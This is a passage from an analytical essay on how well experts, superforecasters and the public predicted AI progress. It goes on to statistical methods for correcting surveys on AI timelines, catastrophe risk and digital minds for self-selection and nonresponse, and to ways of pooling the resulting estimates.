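Self-selection probably doesn't explain the experts' lead, since people don't become epidemiologists because they believe one particular epidemic will be large. Epidemics also follow mechanisms that specialists can model, and the forecasts covered less than nine months. Both groups guessed too low, so moving the experts' forecast towards the public's to remove a supposed bias would have made it worse.

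### Early predictions about AI

Early AI specialists were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. It took almost forty years for a computer to beat the world chess champion.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which is close enough to sound exciting but too distant to be checked soon. They also reported that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts, a finding many people have repeated. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. AI Impacts used a revised version of the collection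 to calculate the two-decade gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers.

Most of the 95 predicted dates were still in the future in 2012, so the collection is better evidence of how people choose dates than of who is accurate. The dates that had passed were all too early, so the record at that time favoured the sceptics.

### The tournament's AI questions

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute. MATH contains competition math problems, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages of text.

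| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 1.0 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 1.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 1.1 |
| Olympiad gold standard in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four, and the superforecasters were further off each time. If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

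The gap in log-odds is similar in every row, and the groups ranked the four outcomes in almost the same order. The experts therefore did better because they expected more progress in general, not because they could tell which test AI would master first. The entry model predicts such a uniform shift whether selection or study causes it.

In climate technology, too, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters, but this time progress was slow. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among the superforecasters and $3.50 among the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

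People who are optimistic about the technology in their own field would produce both results without special knowledge. Tichy found this optimism among the top experts in technology Delphi surveys. The AI experts were different people from the climate experts and may have had better reasons for their forecasts, so their success was not necessarily luck. But their lead on four questions is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, because a group that always expected fast progress would have had the same lead.

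Across all 38 questions, experts in their own domains and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance between the 50th and 3rd percentiles. But neither experts nor superforecasters individually beat a simple rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend.

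### Dated milestones

LEAP's forecasts are more recent, and the experts and superforecasters disagreed less in them. The table compares three of these forecasts with what had happened by December 2026. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 | 31% | Similar to experts | 27% | 40.7% |
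| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Chance that AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 | 20.4% | 20.5% | Similar to experts | Solved in September 2026 |

On FrontierMath, the experts' forecasts were about 10 percentage points too low and the public's about 14. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 25% chance of a score above 41.3%, so the result fell just inside the range that experts considered fairly likely. For the public, that threshold was a score of 35%.

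The most accurate forecasters of FrontierMath were probably also among the most self-selected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey of people who chose to forecast that year's AI progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%. They did worse on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, with a forecast 20 points too low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the respondents also underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated how high AI would rank among the public's concerns.

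Forecasts about coding were much too low. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a new model scored 33% soon after the survey closed, which was almost five years earlier than the median expert expected. A reader pointed out that the model had solved five problems out of 15 and that earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump in ability was smaller than it looked.

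The largest misses were in mathematics. AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked researchers when various tasks would become feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could get AI to do them within a year if it tried. Grace and colleagues report that the researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to prove theorems fit for top journals by 2045, 22 years after the survey. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, from the news site The Decoder, reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The researchers' estimate for solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years, or 2050, but it happened after three.

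They did better on software. They gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able, by 2028, to build a payment-processing site from scratch and to download and fine-tune a language model without help. Coding agents could do both by 2026.

Checking dates this early favours people who expected fast progress. If something forecast for 2050 has happened by 2026, we already know the forecast was too late, but we can't show that a 2050 forecast was too early until 2050. The survey's physical tasks, such as wiring a new house (17 years), aren't due yet, and some may happen later than forecast. Questions about a result on a fixed date, such as the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, don't have this problem, and forecasters underestimated progress on those too.

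The superforecasters could still prove more accurate than the experts on another of LEAP's questions. They expect driverless cars to provide 2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the experts expect 7%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland guesses that the experts gave too little weight to regulation and other real-world obstacles. If Mayland is right, the result will resemble the one for climate technology. It would also be relevant to forecasts of transformative AI, which depends on adoption as well as ability.

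### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and similar forecasts from the other two groups. The experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

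On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. On 20 November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can happen with no outside force. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, appeared the same month. Buckmaster disputes how much credit OpenAI deserves for the September result, but on either account AI did a large part of the work.

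The median forecast in every group gave only about a 10% chance that AI would help solve even one of the problems by the end of 2027. Within 15 months, it had helped solve two. Specialists and outsiders made the same mistake, so selection can't explain it.

Official scoring will hide much of this mistake. LEAP's question depends on the Clay Institute reporting a solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication, so the 2027 question will probably resolve as "no". That would give the median expert an excellent score of 0.01. Mayland had read the rules and gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. If the institute confirms a solution by 2030, Mayland will score 0.36 on that question and the median expert 0.63. But the institute took more than seven years to confirm the solution to the one problem solved earlier. If it takes that long this time, people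 who thought AI couldn't do such mathematics will score best.

Many of those who gave high estimates relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a team there was close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. Most people with low estimates either did not mention this or dismissed it as company talk. One cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. The first solution came 20 months after Hassabis's statement, but from a rival company.

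Hassabis had a commercial reason to sound confident and had chosen a career in AI, so a correction for self-selection would have heavily discounted his statement. But he knew about private work that most panellists couldn't see. This resembles the case in the entry model where subtracting the selection shift also removes sound evidence. One accurate prediction doesn't show that AI executives are reliable forecasters, though, and Simon and Newell had inside knowledge too.

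### From timelines to catastrophe

Outsiders who expected slow progress have lost some credibility on timelines. The public has lost more credibility than the superforecasters, who did about as well as the experts on LEAP's questions. By spring 2026 the superforecasters also gave slightly earlier dates for AGI than the experts, so their mistakes in 2022 are a poor reason to dismiss their current timelines.

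Some people would apply the same lesson to forecasts of catastrophe. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, while the AI experts put it at 12%, a gap of 1.8 in log-odds. On the four AI questions that have resolved, the superforecasters were below the experts by an average of 1.2 in log-odds. A habit of assuming that little will change could have caused both gaps. If that habit lowered the superforecasters' catastrophe estimate by the same 1.2 relative to the experts', correcting for it would raise their estimate to about 7% and close two thirds of the gap.

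The tournament's other results make such a large correction hard to justify, because most of the disagreement about extinction remained when participants assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. However, most of those questions weren't about AI, so the analysis could have missed a link between accuracy on AI questions and views on AI risk.

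Fast progress can also be used to argue either way about risk. Worried people can say it leaves less time to make AI safe, while sceptics can answer that AI now solves problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations, and no catastrophe has followed.

That answer is weak evidence because neither side expected a catastrophe so soon. If the risk is the same every year until 2100, a 12% forecast for the whole period implies a 99.3% chance of getting through the first four years safely, and a 2.13% forecast implies a 99.9% chance. Four safe years therefore change the odds between the two views by about half a percent. The change is even smaller if the risk comes mostly later in the century.

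The evidence therefore supports moving the superforecasters' risk estimates towards the experts' only to the extent that the superforecasters based them on an expectation of slow progress. The experts also underestimated progress, so some of their risk estimates may need to rise too.

The same question about whether skill transfers applies to AI forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that AI agents probably now match skilled human forecasters on a standard test. These agents never chose a career, but they learned from text written by people who did, so they may not be the unselected outsiders that surveys lack. The test also consists of ordinary questions with early answers. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) argues that researchers now need to learn how this success declines on less traditional questions.

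### Substitutes for a record on consciousness

Nobody has a scored record on whether machines are conscious. But forecasts about digital minds depend partly on AI timelines, and forecasters can have a track record on those. Suppose two people each give a 15% chance of digital minds by 2040, and both think these minds would require AGI. One gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 50% chance that it would be conscious. The other gives 75% and 20%. If both raise their estimate for AGI by 2040 to 80% because of recent progress, the first person's estimate for digital minds rises to 40% and the second's only to 16%. The seven professional forecasters in Caviola and Saad's survey had a median of 15%, which alone doesn't show whether their reasoning was closer to the first person's or the second's.

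The closest thing to a scored forecast about consciousness itself is a bet that the neuroscientist Christof Koch made with the philosopher David Chalmers in 1998. Koch bet that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years, and he conceded in 2023. The bet shows that at least one leading specialist was too optimistic about the science, but it did not cover machine consciousness.

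Scientists can also predict the results of experiments. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), the Cogitate Consortium had supporters of the two theories agree in advance on what each theory predicted, then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories. Repeated tests of this kind could show which scientists understand human consciousness best, but someone could predict brain activity perfectly and still be wrong about whether a computer can feel anything.

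Skill at predicting experiments may not depend on specialism. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to forecast how 15 incentives and messages would affect people's effort at a simple task. The experts estimated the sizes of the effects better than non-experts, but were no better at ranking them. The experts' accuracy did not correlate with their field, academic rank or citations.

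Predictions of other people's opinions can be scored soonest. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, for example, AI researchers did badly at guessing their peers' forecasts for 2034. A bad score like this can reveal that people are generalising from an unusual circle of acquaintances. But this test shares a weakness with the tournament's reciprocal scoring, because people who all joined a field with the same leaning could predict one another perfectly and all be wrong.

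Forecasters could also predict when AI will acquire abilities that some theory links to consciousness, such as keeping track of its own errors. Researchers could score these forecasts as they score forecasts about benchmarks. The scores would show who understands AI's abilities, but they would be evidence about consciousness only if one accepts the theory, and people may have entered the field because of their views on the theory.

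## Adjusting for who enters a field and who answers

When forecasts can't be scored against outcomes, as with AI consciousness, correcting for self-selection means working out whose views are missing. A survey of specialists leaves out people in the field who didn't reply and everyone who never joined the field. These omissions need separate corrections. If every digital minds researcher replied, there would be no nonresponse bias, but the survey would still include only people who had found digital minds worth studying.

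### Weighting the answers

The usual correction for nonresponse gives more weight to respondents from groups that seldom replied. To apply it, organisers need to know each group's share of everyone they invited. For the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, the organisers had a database of the 7,685 philosophers on their list. They estimated each person's specialism from their publications and their gender from their first name.

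Metaphysicians and epistemologists, broadly defined, made up 1.54 times as large a share of the respondents as of the people invited. To correct for this, each of them counts as 1/1.54, or 0.65, of a person. Women's share of the respondents was only 0.77 times their share of the people invited, so each woman counts as about 1.3 people.

Few results changed by more than three percentage points when the organisers adjusted for specialism and gender. The share who thought some future AI systems will be conscious fell from 37.9% to 35.2%, and the share who thought some current systems are conscious rose from 3.3% to 3.9%. These figures include people who skipped the question in the total, so they are a little lower than the unweighted ones given earlier. The largest change was in the share who thought true contradictions are impossible, which fell from 54.2% to 44.8%.

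The bias can be large even if weighting changes the results only slightly. Weighting assumes that, within each group, the people who answered have the same views as those who didn't. Suppose that half of 1,000 philosophers of mind think AI could be conscious, and that 30% of this half reply, compared with 15% of the other half. The survey then receives 150 replies from the first half and 75 from the second, so 67% of the replies favour conscious AI. Giving philosophers of mind more or less weight changes how much that 67% counts in the total, but doesn't correct it to 50%. The PhilPapers organisers think it likely that biases of this kind remain in their results.

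Weighting can make the error larger. Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, studied a Norwegian survey about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Statistics Norway had invited a random sample of adults and could look up the true answers in official records, even for people who never replied. Among those offered the largest rewards for taking part, the respondents' rate of job loss was 2.1 percentage points too high before weighting and 4.6 points too high after weighting by age, gender, schooling and immigration status.

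### Worst-case bounds

Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, worked out what a survey can establish without any assumption about the people who are missing from it. Let r be the response rate, a the share of respondents who agree with a statement, and b the unknown share of nonrespondents who agree. Then

true share = r × a + (1 − r) × b

The true share of a surveyed group that holds a view is r × a + (1 − r) × b, where r is the response rate, a is the share among respondents, and b is the share among nonrespondents. Since b must lie between 0 and 1, the true share must lie between r × a and r × a + (1 − r). In the PhilPapers Survey, 23% of the philosophers responded, and about 39% of those who answered the question accepted conscious future AI. The lower bound is therefore 0.23 × 0.39, or 9%. Adding the 77% who didn't respond gives an upper bound of 86%.

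The distance between the bounds equals the share of people who didn't respond, so inviting ten times as many philosophers would narrow it only if a larger share replied. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error in Election Polls*, give the example of a New York Times poll of 1,532 voters with a stated margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. Only about 1.4% of the voters called took part, so the worst-case bounds were almost 99 points apart.

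Bounds are more useful when more people respond. In Manski's example, researchers interviewed 106 homeless men in Minneapolis. Six months later they found 64 of them, of whom 21 had homes. The share of the original group with homes was therefore between 20%, if none of the missing men had found one, and 59%, if all of them had.

The same calculation applies to AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which had a response rate of about 15%. If exactly half of the respondents put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or more, the share of all invited researchers who would do so is between 7.5% and 92.5%.

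Dominitz and Manski recommend reporting the midpoint of the bounds because it minimizes the largest possible error. For the philosophers, the midpoint is 47%, which is higher than the share of respondents who accepted conscious AI. The midpoint is a sensible guard against the worst case but a poor best guess, since using it as one means assuming that nonrespondents are evenly divided, and there is no particular reason to think they are.

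A more useful approach is to state an assumption about the nonrespondents. If between 20% and 50% of them would accept conscious future AI, the share among all the philosophers is between 24% and 47%. A reader who finds that assumed range too narrow can recalculate with a wider one.

### Selection models

The economist James Heckman developed a model in the 1970s that replaces the bounds with a single estimate. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) sets it out as two equations, which for a survey of opinion could be:

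opinion = μ + u

willingness to answer = c + d × payment + v

Here μ is the average opinion in the whole population, in log-odds, and a person answers the survey if their willingness is above zero. The terms u and v stand for everything else that affects a person's opinion and their willingness, and the model assumes that both follow normal curves. If people with high estimates are keener to answer, u and v have a positive correlation and the respondents' average is too high. The model implies that

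respondents' average = μ + k × h

where k depends on how closely opinion and willingness go together, and h depends only on the response rate. When 20% of people respond, h is 1.40. When 40% respond, it is 0.97, and when everyone responds, it is zero.

An ordinary survey gives one average, which isn't enough to work out both μ and k. Suppose the organisers offer payment to a random half of the people they invite. Without payment, 20% respond and their average credence is 30%. With payment, 40% respond and their average is 25%. In log-odds, the two averages are −0.85 and −1.10, so k is 0.25/0.43, or about 0.58. Then μ is −0.85 − 0.58 × 1.40, or −1.66, which is a credence of 16%. The people who needed payment were more sceptical than those who didn't, and under the model, the people who still didn't reply are more sceptical again.

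The method needs something that affects whether people respond but not what they think. Randomised payment probably qualifies, since a $50 payment would change few people's views on machine consciousness. Age would not qualify, because older researchers may be less likely to respond and may also have different views. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) replaces payment with repeated reminders, which most surveys already send.

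Without such a variable, the estimate depends entirely on the assumption about normal curves. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) tested how much this matters by analysing a political survey with and without an extra variable, how easily people could get online. Including this variable changed the estimated correlation between opinion and response by no more than 0.02 when assumed nonresponse was 50%, but by up to 0.05 when it was 80%. Nonresponse in the large surveys of AI researchers has been 85% or more. The estimate relies on the assumption because, as *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation* (2026) explains, the effect of selection is close to a straight line over most of its range, so the data can hardly distinguish it from the ordinary effects of characteristics such as age.

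The model can be badly wrong even when payment is randomised. The Norwegian survey gave randomly chosen groups different chances of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Participation was 45.7% among people with no chance of winning and 51.6% among those with the highest chance. The table shows what Dutz and colleagues would have concluded about employment before the lockdown without the official records.

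| Method | Share of adults with a job |
|---|---|
| Official records | 57% |
| Respondents with no chance of a reward | 63% |
| Respondents with the best chance of a reward | 68% |
| Worst-case bounds | 30% to 83% |
| Heckman's model | 83% |

The reward mostly attracted people with jobs, so the model predicted that the remaining nonrespondents were even more likely to have one. But many of them had probably never seen the invitation. The reminders, which reached some of these people, brought in respondents who were less likely to have a job. Dutz and colleagues built a model that distinguishes overlooking a survey from refusing it, and its estimates were closer to the truth.

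Surveys on AI probably have the same problem. Payment might bring in busy engineers at AI companies, and reminders might bring in people who missed the first email. Neither would reveal much about someone like Hubert Dreyfus, who saw the questionnaire and thought it was misguided.

Random payments are still a good way to detect nonresponse bias, even if they can't remove it. If response has nothing to do with opinion, people offered different amounts should give the same answers on average. In Norway the groups differed, with 7.5% of respondents who had no chance of a reward having applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of those with the best chance. Grace has tried different payments over the years to raise the response rate among AI researchers. Randomising the amount within a single survey would add this test at little extra cost, although equal answers wouldn't rule out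 different opinions among people who refuse at any price.

### Measuring who enters a field

None of these methods affects the selection shift. In the entry model, a specialist gap is the sum of the selection shift and the learning effect, so researchers need to measure at least one of the two separately. There are four main ways to try.

The most direct method is to survey newcomers before they start studying and again later, along with similar people who chose another subject. Suppose that students joining a programme on digital minds give an average credence of 40% that such minds will exist by 2040, and their former classmates give 20%. The selection shift is 0.98 in log-odds. Three years later, the averages are 50% and 30%. Both have risen by 10 percentage points, but in log-odds the classmates' average has risen more, by 0.54 compared with 0.41. If news during those years affected both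 groups equally in log-odds, study itself left the students' average 0.13 lower than it would otherwise have been.

This design fails if the researchers lose track of people who leave. Suppose all the students start at 40%, and studying the subject moves half of them to 60% and the other half to 20%. If the second half leave the field, a survey of those who remain will show a learning effect of 0.81 in log-odds. Including the people who left brings the average, also taken in log-odds, down to 38%, which is almost no change. The first survey also has to come early, because applicants to a programme on digital minds have usually read about the subject already and may give the answer they think the selectors want.

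Asking specialists to recall what they used to believe is much quicker, and it is how De Cruz studied philosophers of religion. It gives an estimate of the average belief at entry, though only for people who stayed. If specialists remember their old views as closer to their present ones than they were, the method will underestimate learning and attribute too much of the gap to selection. Specialists who exaggerate how much their views changed will cause the opposite error.

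Researchers could measure how accurately specialists remember their earlier views. The PhilPapers organisers have answers from the same philosophers in 2009 and 2020, so they could ask these people what they said in 2009 and compare the replies with the record. For AI researchers, old blog posts and application essays could serve as the record.

A third approach is to pay people to study a question they did not choose. If the organisers randomly assign some volunteers to study AI consciousness and the others to study something unrelated, any later difference between the groups' average views is a learning effect. Subtracting this effect from the specialist gap gives an estimate of the selection shift, if nothing else contributes to the gap. The experiment that gave brief economics lessons to randomly chosen participants worked this way.

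A serious version of such an experiment would be expensive. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, each group needs about 140 people for an 80% chance of detecting a learning effect of 0.5. Paying one group $50 an hour to study for 80 hours, as long as the median sceptic spent on the 2023 project about AI risk, would cost more than half a million dollars, and 80 hours is very little compared with a career. The result would also depend on who wrote the reading list, and on whether people who would never have chosen the subject learn from it the same way as those who would.

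Fellowship programmes could run a cheaper version. Most reject some applicants who are almost as good as those they accept. If a programme drew lots among the borderline applicants, it could compare the views of the winners and losers a few years later. Both groups wanted to study the question, so a difference between them could not come from self-selection. However, some of the losers would probably study it anyway, which would make the learning effect look smaller than it is.

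The last design compares subfields that require similar knowledge but whose members differ in how far they take an answer for granted. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* comes close. It describes the people at the AGI conferences as committed to the view that AI research should return to general intelligence, whereas the most-cited AI authors mostly did other technical work. The AGI group expected HLMI only ten years sooner, but the two groups disagreed more about what would follow. The median AGI researcher gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. The median most-cited author gave 50%, a gap of 2.2 in log-odds.

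That gap would measure how differently the two subfields select people only if both groups knew equally much about the question. But AGI researchers had probably spent longer thinking about machines that surpass humans. The most-cited authors were also older and more senior than most academics, and less than half as likely to reply as the AGI researchers. People at the philosophy conference gave 60%, but most did no technical work, so their answer may reflect different knowledge as well as different leanings.

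Comparing subfields also misses any selection they share. Everyone in both groups had chosen to work on AI, and if optimism about machines drew them all to the field, the gap between the groups would not reveal it. For transformative AI, it might be better to compare researchers who make language models cheaper to run with those who make them safer, since their training is similar. For consciousness, it might be better to compare scientists who study anaesthesia with those who study digital minds, although their knowledge overlaps much less.

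### Counting how far specialists have moved

Some of these designs record how individual specialists have changed their minds, which suggests a simpler correction. An outsider could ignore specialists' current estimates and count only how far those estimates have moved since the specialists began. Suppose three specialists have gone from 80% to 85%, from 50% to 60%, and from 10% to 20%. Averaged in log-odds, their current estimate is 56% and their movement is 0.52. An outsider who starts at 20% and adds this movement ends at 30%.

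This removes the leanings that specialists started with, and it doesn't require knowing how strongly belief affects entry. But it also removes anything they learned before they entered the field. In the earlier entry-model example, a sound piece of evidence moves everyone who sees it from 20% to 80%, and 31% of the entrants have seen it beforehand. Those entrants don't move after entering, and the others move by 2.77 in log-odds, so the average movement is 1.92. An outsider at 20% who adds that average will reach 63%, although the evidence justifies 80%.

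Confirmation bias is a more serious problem, because it moves people without any new evidence. People who already lean towards a claim tend to be generous to arguments for it and hard on arguments against it. Suppose the evidence in a field is perfectly balanced, but studying it takes people who began at 80% up to 90% and people who began at 20% down to 10%. Each person moves by 0.81 in log-odds, up or down. If eight out of ten entrants began at 80%, the average movement is +0.49, and an outsider who adopted it would go from 20% to 29%. The average movement therefore still depends on self-selection, which determined how many people were biased in each direction.

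One remedy is to average the movements of initial believers and initial sceptics separately and weight the two averages equally. In this example they are +0.81 and −0.81, which cancel out. If the evidence had also favoured the claim by 0.5, believers would have moved by +1.31 and sceptics by −0.31. These average 0.5, the true strength of the evidence. The method works only if the bias is equally strong on both sides, and the sceptics' average will be unreliable if the field has few initial sceptics.

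If both groups' answers move in the same direction, the shift is hard to explain by confirmation bias and is fairly good evidence that they learned something. If their answers move apart, bias is a likely cause. Movement towards each other is harder to interpret, because careless first answers can produce it. Someone who believes 50% but carelessly writes 80% will seem to have become more sceptical the next time they answer.

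In De Cruz's survey, initial nonbelievers were more likely to convert than initial theists, so weighting the two groups equally would make the study of religion appear to favour theism. That conclusion would be unreliable because the survey omits people who left the field.

In the 2023 project on AI risk, the sceptics' median moved by +0.18 in log-odds and the concerned participants' by −0.29. If the two groups are weighted equally, the average shift is −0.05, so an outsider who began at 5% and applied this shift would end at about 4.8%. That small fall is doubtful because political news accounted for part of the concerned participants' movement.

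If outsiders began to count changes of mind, specialists would also have a reason to exaggerate them. "I used to be a sceptic" is already a persuasive way to begin an argument, and anyone can say it. Estimates that people wrote down before entering the field would be much harder to embellish.

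## Combining specialist and outsider estimates

Correcting each group's estimate as well as possible still leaves two estimates, and people usually need one. Pooling means combining several probabilities into one by a stated rule, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the corrections.

### Two ways to average

One way to combine the estimates is to average the probabilities, and another is to average the log-odds and convert the result back into a probability. At the end of the 2023 project on AI risk, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 20%. Averaging the probabilities gives 10%. The log-odds are −6.72 and −1.39, which average −4.06, or 1.7%, about a sixth of the first result. The choice of method matters much less when the estimates are closer together. For 15% and 50.5%, the two methods give 33%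 and 30%.

Averaging probabilities makes sense if one person is right and there is no way to tell which. If the sceptic and the concerned participant are equally likely to be right, the overall chance of catastrophe is 10%. It would still be 10% if the sceptic had said one in a million, but the average of the log-odds would fall to 0.05%.

Averaging log-odds makes sense if people started from the same prior and then saw different evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that the average is then the credence of someone who saw evidence of average strength. Log-odds are also convenient for correcting self-selection, because the selection shift is a difference in log-odds.

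Neither rule adds the evidence together. Suppose two people start at 20%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Both reach 50%, and so does their average under either rule, but someone with both pieces would reach 80%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best way to combine them, because it does not collect each forecaster's information.

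The usual remedy is extremizing, which pushes the pooled probability further towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that when forecasters hold different information, a small amount of extremizing is more likely to improve a pooled forecast than to harm it.

Extremizing is risky when forecasters share a leaning. Suppose specialists average 60% but would have averaged 40% without self-selection, a shift of 0.81 in log-odds. Doubling the log-odds, a simple way to extremize, turns 60% into 69% but would have turned 40% into 31%, so the error in log-odds doubles too. Specialists who read the same papers also have less independent information to combine, which gives less reason to extremize.

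### Why more specialists do not remove a shared bias

Averaging works well against errors that differ from person to person, because some are too high and others too low. It does nothing about an error that everyone makes. Write each specialist's answer, in log-odds, as

answer = θ + b + e

where θ is the answer an unbiased group would give, b is a shift common to the whole group, and e is the individual's own error. If the individual errors are independent with variance v, and our uncertainty about b has variance τ², then the average of n answers has

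error variance = v/n + τ²

Recruiting more people shrinks v/n towards zero and leaves τ² untouched. The table uses a v of 2.25 and a τ² of 0.5.

| Specialists | Error variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 1.66 |
| 18 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Almost all the benefit comes from the first 20 or so people. With these values, even an unlimited number of specialists would be worth only as much as 4.5 (v/τ²) independent people with no common shift. Adding a second group helps more, if its shift has a different source. Seven forecasters with the same v and τ² have an error variance of 0.82 on their own, but combining them with 18 specialists lowers the variance to 0.35, which is less than any number of specialists could reach alone.

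In practice, groups of forecasters share errors. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) found that the judgements of professional forecasters surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia did not scatter evenly around the true values. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that these medians did not beat a rule that extended the current trend.

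### Digital minds by 2040

Caviola and Saad's survey provides two estimates to combine, one from digital minds researchers and one from professional forecasters, but every other input to the calculation is an assumption.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' answer | 50.5% (0.020 in log-odds) | Median of 18 digital minds researchers |
| Outsiders' answer | 15% (−1.735) | Median of 7 professional forecasters |
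| Individual variance, v | 2.25 for both groups | Assumed, as in the entry model |
| Variance of the common shift, τ² | 0.5 for both groups | Assumed |
| Connection between the groups' shifts | None | Assumed |
| Average log-odds | Same as the median's | Assumed |
| Selection shift | 0 at first, then 0.8 for the specialists | Assumed |

The specialists' error variance is 2.25/18 + 0.5, or 0.625, and the forecasters' is 2.25/7 + 0.5, or 0.821. Inverse-variance weighting gives each group a weight proportional to 1 divided by its error variance, which produces the smallest error if the assumptions hold. Here the specialists get 1.60/(1.60 + 1.22), or about 0.57, and the forecasters get 0.43. Then

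pooled log-odds = 0.568 × 0.020 + 0.432 × (−1.735) = −0.738

which is a probability of 32%.

If self-selection raised the specialists' answer by 0.8 in log-odds, subtracting this lowers their estimate from 50.5% to 31% and the pooled estimate to 23%. Attributing the entire gap of 1.75 to selection would lower the pooled estimate to the forecasters' own 15%.

The forecasters' estimates may also need correcting. Some forecasters may have left to work on AI, which could have shifted the remaining group's estimates too low, by perhaps −0.5. The networks through which Caviola and Saad recruited the forecasters could have shifted the estimates by +0.5. The table gives the pooled estimate for each combination of shifts, all of which are assumed.

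| Specialists' shift | Forecasters' shift −0.5 | Forecasters' shift 0 | Forecasters' shift +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 32% | 28% |
| 0.4 | 32% | 28% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 27% | 23% | 20% |
| 1.2 | 23% | 19% | 16% |

Some of the assumptions have little effect on the uncorrected estimate of 32%. Individual answers may vary more than a v of 2.25 allows, since AI researchers' answers to a similar question in 2024 implied a σ of about 2.5. Using that σ for both groups raises the estimate only to 34%. Allowing for medians being noisier than averages raises it, on its own, to 33%.

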